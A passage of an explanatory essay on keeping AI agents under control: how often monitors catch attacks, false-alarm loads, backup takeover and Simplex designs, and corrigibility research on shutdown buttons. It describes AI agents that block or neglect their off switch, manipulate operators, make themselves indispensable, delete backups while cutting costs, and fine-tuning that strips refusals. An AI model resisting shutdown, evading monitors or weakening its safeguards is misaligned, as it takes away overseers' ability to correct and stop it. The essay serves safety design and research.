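The 50% figure matches the share of attacks that the monitoring caught at least once in ten attempts. It cannot be the share of individual runs in which the monitoring raised an alarm. The 8 attacks that it always caught account for 80 alarms, and the other 12, which it caught between one and nine times each, add between 12 and 108. The total is therefore between 92 and 188 alarms in 400 runs, or 23% to 47%.

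The distinction matters for an agent that misbehaves repeatedly. If a monitor had an independent 50% chance of catching each attempt, it would catch 99.9% of attacks within ten attempts, so an operator could expect to catch an agent that kept trying. Anthropic's monitoring caught only half of the attacks within ten attempts, and an agent that happened on one of the others could repeat it many times without raising an alarm. Running the same monitor more often would help little, but adding a second monitor with different weaknesses might help a lot. Some attacks that were never caught may still be detectable, because an attack with a 26% chance of detection on each attempt would escape ten times in a row in about one case out of twenty.

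People who search for weaknesses can find ones that a fixed set of tests misses. Axios reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

A detection rate may also apply to only part of the system. In April 2026, Anthropic corrected its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview to clarify that such attack tests had covered one key component of its monitoring, not the full system. The figures in the table have a similar limit. After the monitor flags a transcript, a second AI model filters out common kinds of false alarm, and Anthropic had not evaluated that filter. If it removed half of the real cases the monitor flagged, a detection rate of 91% would fall to about 45% before any person saw an alert.

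### The false-alarm problem

A filter is hard to avoid, because even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when the danger is rare. Suppose an AI provider handles a million sessions a day, of which one is dangerous. Its monitor catches 90% of dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. On an average day it raises

- 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 real alarms;
- 999,999 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alarms.

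Each real alarm therefore comes with roughly 1,000 false ones. At five minutes per alarm, checking them all takes staff 83 hours a day, which is more than ten people working eight-hour shifts. Raising the detection rate to 100% would barely change this. To get one false alarm for each real one, the provider would have to cut its false-alarm rate from one in a thousand to about one in a million.

The result depends heavily on how rare the danger is. After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests and flagged six as involving real incidents, or about one in 23,500, according to akmaier in *When the Digital Cage Cracks*. On those runs, the same invented monitor would raise about 141 false alarms and five real ones. One person could check them all in two days, so false alarms are a poor reason not to check tests like these. Yet the earliest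 incident went undetected for about three months, and Anthropic began its review only on July 23, as the Office of Rep. Greg Casar noted in a letter to the company.

Anthropic writes that, in ordinary use, its monitor of coding agents flagged about 10,000 cases a week. A filter removed some of these, another AI tool summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week. Neither the monitor nor employees had found any action that would contribute significantly to a catastrophe. Employees also approve some of the agents' commands before they run, but Anthropic found this check weak against even simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant. It suspects that people grow careless because almost nothing they review is malicious. The volunteers who searched for rare tools had the same problem.

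A provider can deal with this by combining filtering and seeding. Suppose it adds a filter that removes 99% of false alarms and keeps 90% of real ones. Staff then see about 10 false alarms a day instead of 1,000, and the overall detection rate falls from 90% to 81%. If the provider also plants 10 cases a day among the alarms that staff review, they should report about half of what they see, and managers can count how many planted cases they miss. This doubles the workload to about 20 alarms a day, which is still far below the original number.

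Seeding on this scale is risky because staff who see ten planted cases a day may assume that a real one is planted too. Airports deal with this by telling screeners that an image was a test only after they have responded to it. The provider could likewise hide the list of planted cases from the reviewer until the reviewer has decided whether to order a stop.

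## Checking a backup that has never taken over

After the monitor has paged an engineer and the stop command has halted the agents, customers with urgent requests still need an answer within five minutes. The older model is meant to provide those answers, but it has never had to. A takeover has five steps: someone or something notices that the main system has failed, the backup receives the current state of the work, control switches to the backup, the backup handles the full load, and control later returns to the main system. Staff can message the older model to check that it still replies, but that tests none of these steps.

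### Noticing the failure and handing over the state

Everyone knows the agents are down when an engineer has just stopped them, but agents can also fail while they appear to work. If they start giving fluent but wrong answers, a program that checks every minute whether they reply will report no problem, and the backup never takes over.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built a backup for a neural network that balances a pendulum on a rotating arm. Every two milliseconds, their monitor checks whether the network has delivered a fresh output, which catches crashes and delays, and whether the pendulum is close to falling, which catches outputs that arrive on time but are wrong.

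Two angles and their speeds are enough to describe the pendulum, but a conversation with a customer has no such short description, so the company might train another model to recognise bad answers. The National Academies warn that a learned detector also makes errors, especially with novel cases. A network learns only the features that its training task requires, so it may not detect a new case that differs in a feature that never varied in training. If every wrong answer in the training data sounded hesitant, the detector may let a confident wrong answer through.

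The older model also needs a record of the refunds the agents have already sent. The company's specification allows the model's customer data to be up to a day old, which is too loose. Suppose the agents send 6,000 refunds a day. A copy from 24 hours ago lacks all of them, and if 1% of those customers write again during the takeover, the older model may pay 60 refunds twice, at a cost of up to $12,000.

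Nesti and colleagues avoid the handover. The backup's side of the computer reads the sensors and passes the measurements to the neural network, so the backup always has the current state. The company could similarly let both models read the same live database. But a hijacked agent could then corrupt the records the backup relies on, so the company would still need separate copies.

Staff should test a stored copy by restoring from it. A nightly copying program can report success after copying an empty file, or after encrypting the data with a key stored only on the server that the backup is meant to replace. The copy may also be intact but take too long to restore. At 100 megabytes a second, restoring two terabytes takes about five and a half hours, and only five minutes are allowed. Keeping several kinds of copy is little help if nobody has restored from any of them. In a proper test, staff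 restore the data to a separate server that cannot reach the originals, start the older model there, ask it about refunds they already know the details of, and time the whole process.

### The Simplex architecture and the recoverable region

A backup with perfect data can still take over too late. The computer scientist Lui Sha proposed a way to prevent this in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. His Simplex architecture has a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a rule for switching between them. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, describes the aim as keeping the simple controller's safety while gaining the complex controller's features.

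Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with sorting. An engineer has a slow sorting program that she has proved correct and a fast one that she can't verify. She runs the fast one inside a small verified program that lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. When the fast program finishes, the small one checks that the list is in order, which is much quicker than sorting. If the list is out of order or the fast program overruns its time limit, the slow program sorts the items instead. The result is always correct, even if a person sorting by hand replaces the fast program.

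A physical system rarely allows such a check, because nobody can tell whether one steering command is "correct". Sha's solution is to ask whether the backup could still rescue the system after the command. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, call the set of states from which the backup can keep the system safe the recoverable region. In symbols,

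R = {x : if the backup takes control in state x, the system stays safe from then on}.

The switching rule lets a command through only if every state that could follow it lies in R. Otherwise the backup takes over immediately. If the system starts in R, each permitted command keeps it there, and each takeover happens while the backup can still keep the system safe. The system therefore stays safe whatever the complex controller does, provided that the monitor predicts the next state correctly and the backup works everywhere in R. Maderbacher and colleagues point out that many designers assume the backup is correct, and that without verification the architecture loses all its safety guarantees.

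As an example, take a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Its backup is an emergency brake that responds half a second after the order and then slows the car by 8 m/s every second. With speed v, response time τ and deceleration a, the distance it needs is

d = vτ + v²/(2a) = 10 + 25 = 35 metres.

At this speed, the recoverable region is every distance of at least 35 metres. If the monitor checks every tenth of a second, the car covers two metres between checks, so the monitor must order braking as soon as it measures less than 37 metres. If the order comes s metres too late, the car hits the obstacle at a speed of √(2as).

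| Delay after the last safe moment | Distance left when the order comes | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 34 metres | 14 km/h |
| 0.25 seconds | 30 metres | 32 km/h |
| 0.5 seconds | 25 metres | 46 km/h |

The brake works perfectly in every row. It would also pass any test in which engineers trigger it on an empty track and measure the stopping distance. On a wet road that halves the deceleration, the car needs 60 metres to stop. If the monitor still used the 35-metre limit, the car would hit the obstacle at 51 km/h. Engineers therefore have to test the backup and the switching rule together, under the conditions in which they will operate.

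Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight control software is complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws developed for the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years by then. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary controller can handle. Sha counts the 747's control laws as simple because engineers understand them well. The company's older model is less like them than it seems, because it is merely less capable than its successor, and nobody has verified it either. For the most urgent requests, such as blocking a stolen card, a fixed form that freezes the account would be closer to Sha's idea.

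### Simplex with learned controllers

Engineers now use Simplex around neural networks. The research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes it as the safety layer for learned systems in operation, because testing and verification cannot cover everything such a system will encounter.

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues tested a version for a delivery robot that must stay within one metre of its path. They used two backup controllers, one driving at 1 m/s and the other at 1.5 m/s. For each controller, they calculated in advance the positions and headings from which it could recover, depending on how sharply the path curves. The robot looks up the result for the stretch of path ahead.

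They first simulated the robot with the same simplified equations they had used to calculate the regions. In 4,000 runs, they reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds. The monitor checked only one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres. A more realistic simulation added wheel slip and sensor noise. The table shows the robot's largest distance from a circular path in that simulation. Each figure is based on 30 runs.

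| How far ahead the monitor looked | Faster backup | Slower backup |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 3.28 m | 1.94 m |
| 0.1 seconds | 1.69 m | 1.64 m |
| 0.25 seconds | 1.22 m | 1.09 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.81 m | 0.70 m |
| 0.75 seconds | 0.46 m | 0.47 m |

Every row uses the same backups, and only the moment of the switch differs. A look-ahead that was sufficient in the idealised simulation let the robot stray more than three metres once its wheels could slip. Looking 0.5 seconds ahead kept it within the limit, though by the rule of three, 30 runs without a violation are still consistent with a violation rate of up to 10%. With 0.75 seconds the robot stayed closer to its path, but the monitor switched to the backup more cautiously, leaving the main controller less freedom.

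The main controller in these simulations was a copy of the backup with sabotaged steering, so the simulations show little about how learned controllers fail. Jäger and colleagues also report that on the physical robot the architecture protected against the errors of a neural network trained to imitate another driver. The switching decision took at most 4.13 milliseconds, less than a tenth of the control step.

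Nesti and colleagues had less time to spare. Their pendulum needs a new command every 4 milliseconds, and the longest of 10,000 measured round trips to the neural network and back took 3.976 milliseconds. If the measurements were independent, up to 0.03% of round trips could still miss the deadline, or about one every 13 seconds. The design switches to the backup when an output is late, so a missed deadline should lead to a spurious takeover rather than a fall. In their demonstration, someone pushed the pendulum, the network began to lose control, and the backup regained control.

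They concede that guaranteeing stability requires checking the predicted next state, whereas their monitor checks only the current one. In theory, a single bad command could put the pendulum beyond recovery before the next check. They left out the prediction partly because computing time was limited and partly because this had never happened in their experiments. Its absence from the experiments is weak evidence, for the same reason that the company's silent year is. Their better argument is that their estimate of the recoverable region is typically smaller than the true region, which leaves a margin. When they varied the parameters of their pendulum model by 5%, they found no state inside the estimate from which the backup failed. They add that other designers should take the risk into account.

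A small estimate makes the backup take over when it doesn't need to. Maderbacher and colleagues reduce these unnecessary takeovers by enlarging the region while the system runs. When a simulated racing car is about to leave the known region, their program tries to prove that the backup could recover from the new state. If the proof succeeds, the main controller keeps driving and the program stores the result. A small robot may not have enough computing time for such proofs. Jäger and colleagues instead used about 100 minutes of computing time in advance for each backup controller.

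A few numbers can describe the state of each of these systems, whereas a customer service agent's state includes everything it has read. For one danger, the company can still define a recoverable region with a single number, the amount of money lost. Managers will accept a loss of $50,000, and one hijacked agent can lose $4,000 a minute. If the engineer needs 10 minutes to respond and the stop command needs one, a further $44,000 can go out after the page. The monitor therefore has to page someone before the loss exceeds $6,000, or 30 refunds of $200. If it pages at the fortieth refund, the total loss can reach $52,000 even if the stop command works perfectly.

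### Why two versions fail together

A backup is useless if it fails in the same situation as the main system, as the backup guidance unit on the first Ariane 5 did. If the two systems share software, an obvious remedy is to have two teams write different programs. If each program fails on one demand in 10,000 and they fail independently, both fail on only one in 100 million. Bloomfield and Rushby call this multiplication naive. They write that there is no feasible way to confirm that two systems fail independently, and no strong reason to believe it, because some situations are hard for everyone.

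Suppose 98% of customer requests are easy and both of the company's models always answer them correctly. The other 2% are hard, and each model fails on half of them, independently of the other. Each model then fails on 1% of all requests, so multiplying the rates gives a 0.01% chance that both fail. The true figure is

0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5%,

which is 50 times higher. In general, if q is the chance that either model fails on a given request, and q varies from request to request, then

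P(both fail) = average of q² = (average of q)² + variance of q.

The variance cannot be negative, so two models never do better than the simple product if each request is equally hard for both. They do worse whenever some requests are harder than others, even if the two teams worked independently. Two models can do better than the product only if different requests are hard for each.

In this example, the older model answers 99% of ordinary requests correctly but only 50% of those the newer model got wrong. That 50% corresponds to the common-cause factor β, which an engineer might have guessed was 10%. When the older model takes over, it may receive many of the requests that caused the trouble. The company should therefore collect requests that its current agents got wrong and measure the older model on those. If an attacker hijacked the agents with a malicious message, the test should include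 that message too, because it may still be in the inbox when the older model starts reading.

Two systems can also fail together because they rely on the same information about their surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby describe safety systems for driverless cars that check each planned movement against the main system's list of nearby objects. If the main system has missed a pedestrian, the pedestrian is not on the list, so the check gives no protection. The braking example has the same weakness, because a monitor that doesn't detect the obstacle never calculates that the car is too close.

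Separate sensors help only if the system combines their readings well. In March 2018 in Arizona, an Uber test car with cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner) struck a pedestrian walking a bicycle. Bloomfield and Rushby write that the car first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. As the labels changed, it never predicted her path. A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 112 metres in 5.6 seconds, more than three times the stopping distance in the braking example.

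Bloomfield and Rushby still recommend diverse systems, as long as the final safeguard doesn't depend on them. A nuclear plant usually has a control system for normal operation, a limitation system that steps in when the plant drifts towards its limits, and a separately verified shutdown system. Engineers don't rely on the first two to meet the plant's safety target, but both reduce how often it needs a shutdown. The company could use the older model in a similar way, with the fixed form for freezing accounts as the final safeguard.

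### Carrying the full load

An emergency can also overwhelm a backup that answers every single request correctly. Suppose 40 urgent requests arrive each minute in the busiest hour, and the older model starts one minute after the stop but can answer only 30 a minute. The queue then grows by ten requests a minute. A request that arrives s minutes after the stop waits

1 + s/3 minutes.

Only requests that arrive more than 12 minutes after the stop wait longer than the five-minute limit. A ten-minute drill at full volume would therefore succeed, with a longest wait of 4.3 minutes, but a customer who writes an hour after the stop waits 21 minutes. Customers who get no answer may also write again, which lengthens the queue. To find this fault, staff can send the older model recorded requests from the busiest hour, at their original pace, for as long as a real outage might last. They should repeat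 the test at a higher volume, because an emergency may prompt more people to write.

Backups often share resources that are sufficient as long as few users need them at once. Suppose a provider promises the same spare servers to 20 companies but has enough for only three. If each company needs them 1% of the time, independently of the others, more than three need them at once only about 0.004% of the time. But if an outage at the provider takes down the main servers of all 20, 17 of them have no backup. Each of those 17 could have tested its takeover successfully the week before, because it would have been the only one using the spare servers that day.

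Staff can be the shared resource too. The company's agents might ask a person for help whenever the payment provider returns an error. Ten people who need five minutes per case can handle 120 cases an hour, which is plenty if only a few agents ask each hour. If the payment provider fails and all 300 agents ask at once, the last one waits two and a half hours. A test with one agent would not reveal this delay, so staff should simulate the failure for all 300.

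Stopping is the simplest fallback for a driverless car, but it has a similar problem. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency responders. One stopped car may block a lane, but if a citywide fault stops hundreds at once, they could block the routes fire engines need. Testing that one car can brake safely to a halt would not reveal this danger.

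### Switching back

Returning control too early can cause a cycle of takeovers. In one simulation by Maderbacher and colleagues, the main controller kept filling two connected water tanks, and the backup had to keep closing the valve to stop them overflowing. The main controller regained control whenever that was safe for the next moment, so the two alternated rapidly with the tanks nearly full. The tanks never overflowed, but in a real system each switch adds a risk of failure.

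Nesti and colleagues prevent this by using one threshold for switching to the backup and another for switching back. Their monitor calculates an index that is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable region. The backup takes over at 1 and gives control back only when the index has fallen below 0.1. The company could similarly restart a few agents first and bring back the rest only after an hour without errors.

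The agents also need a record of what the older model did in the meantime. If it sent 200 refunds and recorded them in last year's format, the agents may not recognise the records and may send the money again. Staff can check for this during a planned switch by letting the older model send a refund to an account the company controls, returning control to the agents, and requesting the same refund again, which the agents should refuse.

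## When the AI system can affect its own unused off switch

Unlike a valve, an AI agent can decide that maintaining an unused safety component is a waste of money. Suppose a company tells one of its agents to cut hosting costs. The agent looks for programs that nobody has used in the past year, finds the older model that the company keeps as a backup, and deletes it. The agent has followed its instructions and isn't trying to escape control, but the company no longer has a backup.

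Research on this subject started with the problem of an AI system that resists being shut down. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a machine that must fetch coffee. The machine will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so it has a reason to disable its off switch. Almost any other goal would give it the same reason. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, looked for a design that removes this reason. They call a system corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction by its programmers. One of their criteria is that the system should tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least notify the programmers. The design they examined most closely removes the agent's reason to resist the button, but it also leaves the agent with no reason to keep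 the button working.

### Utility indifference

Soares and colleagues consider an agent that maximises expected utility. Utility measures how well an outcome serves the agent's goal, and expected utility is its average over the possible outcomes. The agent takes one action, the programmers then press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent takes a second action.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 for running normally and 4 for shutting down on request, and there is a 20% chance that someone presses its shutdown button. If the agent leaves the button alone, its expected reward is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8. If it can block the button and doing so reduces its reward by 0.1, it expects 9.9, so it blocks the button. Raising the reward for shutdown to 15 gives the agent a reason to cause a press instead. Leaving the button alone then has an expected reward of 11, but causing a press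 gives 14.9 after the same 0.1 deduction. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent that cannot reach its own button might then do harm on purpose so that the programmers press it.

A shutdown reward of exactly 10 would remove both incentives, but only while running stays worth 10. If the agent wins a lottery and can do far more by running, it again has a reason to resist. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed an adjustment that keeps the two sides equal. He imagined an AI wired to explosives, with a person holding the detonator. If the AI values its own destruction as highly as success, it has no reason to seize the detonator. In the version that Soares and colleagues use, the agent's utility is

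- U_N, if nobody presses the button;
- U_S + f(a), if somebody does.

Here U_N measures success at the normal task, U_S measures how well the agent shuts down, and a is its first action. The adjustment is

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a],

where E means the expected value. In the first example f is 10 − 4 = 6, so a press leaves the agent with 4 + 6 = 10, the same as no press. If the lottery win makes running worth 1,000, f rises to 996 and the two sides are still equal. Blocking the button costs 0.1 and gains nothing, and so does causing a press.

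### Why the agent lets the button break

Now suppose the agent has to maintain the button by making sure that each helper program it starts obeys the button too. This work lowers its score by 0.1 in total. Running scores 10 whether or not the button works. On U_S, a proper shutdown scores 0, and a shutdown that leaves helpers running scores −1,000.

| | Agent maintains the button | Agent lets it break |
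|---|---|---|
| Utility if nobody presses | 9.9 | 10 |
| U_S after a press | 0 | −1,000 |
| Adjustment f | 9.9 | 1,010 |
| Utility after a press | 9.9 | 10 |

The agent lets the button break, because that is better by 0.1 whether or not the button is pressed. The penalty of 1,000 makes no difference, because the adjustment grows by the same amount and cancels it. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent takes any saving, however small, no matter how bad the failed shutdown would be. The likelihood of an emergency doesn't matter either.

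Without the adjustment, if the chance of a press is 1%, maintaining the button is worth 0.99 × 9.9 ≈ 9.8 to the agent, and letting it break is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −0.1. The agent would therefore rather maintain the button than let it break, but it would do better still by blocking the button for 0.1 and skipping the upkeep, which is worth 9.9. An agent that cares what happens after a press has a reason to keep the button working and a reason to stop anyone from using it, and the adjustment removes both reasons.

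Before the button is pressed, the agent acts exactly like one that believes nobody will ever press it. The button is useless to such an agent, so it would use the button's parts for something else if that raised its utility by 0.1. It also wouldn't report a fault in the button if writing to the engineers lowered its utility even slightly. Utility indifference therefore fails the requirement that a system repair its safety measures or report their failure. If the agent's utility is the same whether or not it repairs or reports the fault, it has no preference, and the company would be relying on luck.

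It seemed evident to Armstrong that an AI that rewrites its own goals would keep the adjustment, but he warned that this was not automatically true. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) tested a simple version of indifference and found that it also failed to make systems pass on their shutdown properties to the agents they create.

The same formula can also cause spurious trips. In an example by Soares and colleagues, an agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected utility is 5. It can instead build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10, and the adjustment makes a press worth 10 as well. The agent builds the arm because it then gets 10 either way. An agent of this kind at the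 company might trigger its own shutdown whenever its results looked poor. Soares and colleagues think a different way of calculating the expectation might fix this, but they consider the upkeep flaw harder to fix because the compensation that causes it is central to the method.

### Making the agent prepare for a stop

One such calculation also deals with upkeep. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe a method called causal indifference, which Taylor proposed in 2016. The agent maximises

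E[U_N | do(continue)] + E[U_S | do(stop)],

where "do" means that something outside the agent's influence sets the instruction. The agent has to plan for both instructions and gains nothing by trying to change which one it receives. In the upkeep example, maintaining the button scores 9.9 + 0 = 9.9, and letting it break scores 10 − 1,000 = −990, so the agent maintains it.

The method still doesn't give the agent a reason to keep people properly informed. Carey and Everitt construct a case in which the agent obeys every stop request but first manipulates the operator, who may then fail to request a stop when one is needed. A test that counts how many stop requests the agent obeys would not detect this, because the manipulation happens before the operator decides whether to make a request.

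They also identify a loophole that remains even if the agent always obeys a shutdown command. An agent can make itself so indispensable that stopping it would do more harm than letting it continue, so a sensible operator would never shut it down. They therefore require that people can always stop the agent without a loss. This gives the company another reason to keep the older model in working order, because managers will hesitate to stop the agents if customers with stolen cards have no other way to get help.

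Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, keeps the indifference formula and adds a separate penalty for neglect. In his simulated car factory, the agent at first scores 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. Once people press a button to end petrol car production, each petrol car lowers its score by 2. Without the adjustment, the agent spends part of its production on lobbying people to press the button later, but it stops lobbying when the adjustment is added.

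Holtman then adds a process that will disable electric car production at the tenth step unless the agent prevents this at the third, at the cost of one car. The indifferent agent doesn't give up the car. After people press the button, it builds electric cars for three steps and then produces nothing for the rest of the run. The agent without the adjustment does pay for the protection, but it also lobbies, just as in the upkeep calculation above. Holtman's penalty is

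g = −10,000 if V_S < 5, and 0 otherwise,

where V_S is the most that an agent already working under the post-press rules could still achieve from the current state. With this penalty the agent gives up the one car and still doesn't lobby. The penalty doesn't depend on when people press the button, so it creates no reason to influence them. Holtman adds the corresponding requirement to the list by Soares and colleagues: the agent must have an incentive to maintain the sensors and actuators that a minimally successful shutdown needs.

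His proof assumes, among other things, that nothing in the agent's surroundings makes it change its own reward function. To show what happens when this assumption fails, he adds a character called the Bribal Cat, which offers the agent free cars for deleting the adjustment. In the simulation, the agent accepts a bribe of six cars. The simulated agent also predicts its world perfectly, which no real agent does.

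A more practical objection is that the penalty protects only what V_S measures. Holtman gives the example of a helper agent that builds petrol engines. The rewards after the button is pressed count only finished cars, so the main agent has no reason to make the engine builder stoppable. The company would have the same problem if its shutdown score counted running agents but not the scripts they had launched. The penalty doesn't protect the button itself, either. V_S describes an agent that has already switched to the new rules, so breaking the button doesn't change V_S. In simulations without the penalty, the agent pressed or disabled the button when doing so raised production by 1%, and left it alone when doing so lowered production by 1%.

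Holtman's remedy is to make the button hard to disable. In one design, a remote centre keeps sending the agent signed permission to continue, and the agent's software treats a missing message as a button press. A broken connection would then stop the agent instead of going unnoticed as a broken button does.

An enormous penalty for neglect could lead the system to do too much upkeep. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent that must preserve its shutdown behaviour no matter what could use valuable resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down. The company's specification would therefore need an upper limit on upkeep as well as a lower one.

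### Safe interruptibility

The agents described so far calculate in advance what will happen if someone presses their off switch. An agent that learns by trial and error can acquire a bias against its off switch without that calculation. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong describe a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, which earns it nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting does, so the shutdowns unintentionally teach the robot to stay indoors.

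Orseau and Armstrong's solution has two parts. An interruption temporarily replaces the agent's behaviour, as if the agent had chosen to do something else, so it doesn't appear as an event in the environment. The agent must also learn in a way that ignores these forced actions. One standard method, Q-learning, already does. It stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-term reward for taking action a in state s and updates it after each step:

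Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)].

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, α sets the speed of learning and γ the weight of future rewards. The "max" term uses the best action available next, whether or not the agent takes it, so the estimate for the previous step doesn't fall if an operator forces a worse action. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the action the agent actually takes next, so forced stops lower its estimates and the agent learns to avoid being stopped. Orseau and Armstrong show that a small change to Sarsa fixes this.

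The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. Constant interruptions could prevent this exploration, so a press of the button must sometimes have no effect. In one version of the proof, the chance that a press takes effect at step t can be as high as 1 − c/ln t, where c is a constant between 0 and 1. If c is 1, a press still has about a 7% chance of doing nothing after a million steps. A smaller c makes the button more reliable but lets the agent explore less. An operator who holds the button down will soon succeed, but a company that has promised to halt every agent within a minute would have to allow for this delay.

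Safe interruptibility prevents the use of an off switch from teaching the agent to avoid it, but it doesn't help with the switch's upkeep. By definition, a safely interruptible agent learns to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. If maintaining the radio receiver for the stop signal takes time away from carrying boxes, the agent won't learn to maintain it. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the reward function is correct, so the designers could add a reward for upkeep, but only if they anticipated the need for one.

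### A system whose goal is to shut down

Conitzer takes the opposite approach and gives the system the primary goal of being shut down. Useful work is a secondary goal, which the system pursues while it can't reach the off switch. The system runs inside two nested sandboxes (isolated computing environments) with a simple shutdown button between them. Designers make the outer sandbox as strong as possible but the inner one deliberately weak, so that any worrying ability is enough to break out of it. For example, they could set up a public website that shuts the system down as soon as the system causes anyone to visit it. If the system gained unrestricted internet access, it could achieve its primary goal at once and would have no need to use that access for anything else.

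At the company, such an agent would use stolen administrator rights to shut itself down rather than to switch off the monitor. It would also have a reason to maintain the button. If the agent values shutdown at 100 and running at 10, and upkeep subtracts 0.1, maintaining the button is worthwhile when the agent sees more than about a 1 in 900 chance (0.1/90) of getting to use it. This is the only design discussed here in which the agent values the off switch because it serves the agent's own goal.

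The main objection to agents that seek shutdown, raised by Soares and colleagues, is that such an agent may manipulate or threaten people into switching it off. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) consider this problem less serious and find the approach promising. Conitzer is more cautious, noting that an agent might delay its shutdown to prepare for it, start other AI systems to make sure that it has succeeded, or shut itself down in a destructive way.

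He also sketches a proof that developers who use the method would never build a dangerous system. It needs four assumptions:

- Every dangerous set of abilities includes enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers test a system that can escape but isn't yet dangerous before they build a stronger one.
- That system does escape and presses the button immediately.
- The developers then stop building stronger systems.

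Conitzer calls these assumptions rather strong. The last one may be the hardest to rely on. A system that keeps shutting itself down is no use to its owner, who will be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox a little each time. Staff who raise an alarm threshold after each complaint make the same mistake. Another danger is that people may come to depend on a system that goes years without escaping, and then it works out how to switch itself off.

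Staff can at least partly test the third assumption by giving a test agent an easy way out of the inner sandbox and seeing whether it presses the button right away or finishes its other work first. Conitzer expects that an AI system previously trained to complete every objective might postpone its shutdown to finish them.

### Stopping behaviour that later training can erode

The company's agents are language models, and they have no utility function that anyone can edit. If they stop on request, it is because training made that response likely. The ShutdownMod tests showed that models differ in how reliably they stop. The behaviour is stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and the same weights produce everything else the model does.

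A simple Q-learning agent keeps a separate table entry for each state and action. If nobody interrupts it for a year, the entries for what to do after an interruption stay as they were. A neural network offers no such protection. Suppose the company fine-tunes its model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, and uses 10,000 records of successful refunds. Each step changes the weights in whatever direction reduces the error on those records. For a small step of size η, the resulting change in the model's error on stop requests is approximately

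−η (g_refund · g_stop),

where each g is the gradient, the direction in the space of weights in which that error rises fastest. If the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, training on refunds also improves stopping. If they point in opposite directions, it makes stopping worse. None of the 10,000 records contains a stop request, so nothing in the training corrects a change for the worse. Records in which the agent always finishes its task might well push in that direction.

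Fine-tuning can easily weaken another trained safeguard, the refusal of harmful requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20, and the model then complied with almost any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened refusals, though less severely. The second result is more relevant to the company, which does not intend to remove a safeguard.

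*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, a later paper by Qi and different colleagues presented in 2025, offers an explanation. Safety training mainly changes the first few words of a model's answer, such as an opening apology. If the answer starts differently, the model often continues with the harmful content. Harmful fine-tuning changed those first words the most, and when the researchers limited how much fine-tuning could change them, the safeguard lasted better.

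Both papers are about refusals, so they are only indirect evidence about stopping. But refusing and stopping both require the model to break off its current task, and ordinary training data may contain few examples of either. A stop response may therefore not survive fine-tuning, even if the fine-tuning had nothing to do with stopping.

The company can check this by sending the model the same 200 stop requests before and after each round of fine-tuning. If compliance falls from 99% to 90%, failures will rise from about 2 to about 20. A stop that acts outside the model would still work, but more agents would fail to comply with the stop request that comes first and would leave refunds half finished. The company can also add stop requests to the fine-tuning data so that training exercises this behaviour. It should word them differently from the 200 in the test, since a model may learn to comply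 with particular phrases but not others.

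## Design practices that make silent failure visible or harmless

A test reveals a hidden failure only when someone runs it. To cover the months between tests, the company can design its components so that a failure stops the system, raises an alarm or disrupts everyday work. Each approach has a drawback, usually extra interruptions, and each leaves some failures hidden.

### Turning a failure into a stop

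Air pressure in a pipe that runs the length of a train keeps the brakes off. If a hose bursts or a carriage breaks loose, the pressure falls and the brakes come on. Engineers build electrical safety circuits the same way. A current holds a valve open against a spring, so a cut wire, a blown fuse or a power failure closes it. The deadman on Deepwater Horizon, by contrast, needed battery power to close the blades, so a flat battery could disable it without any sign.

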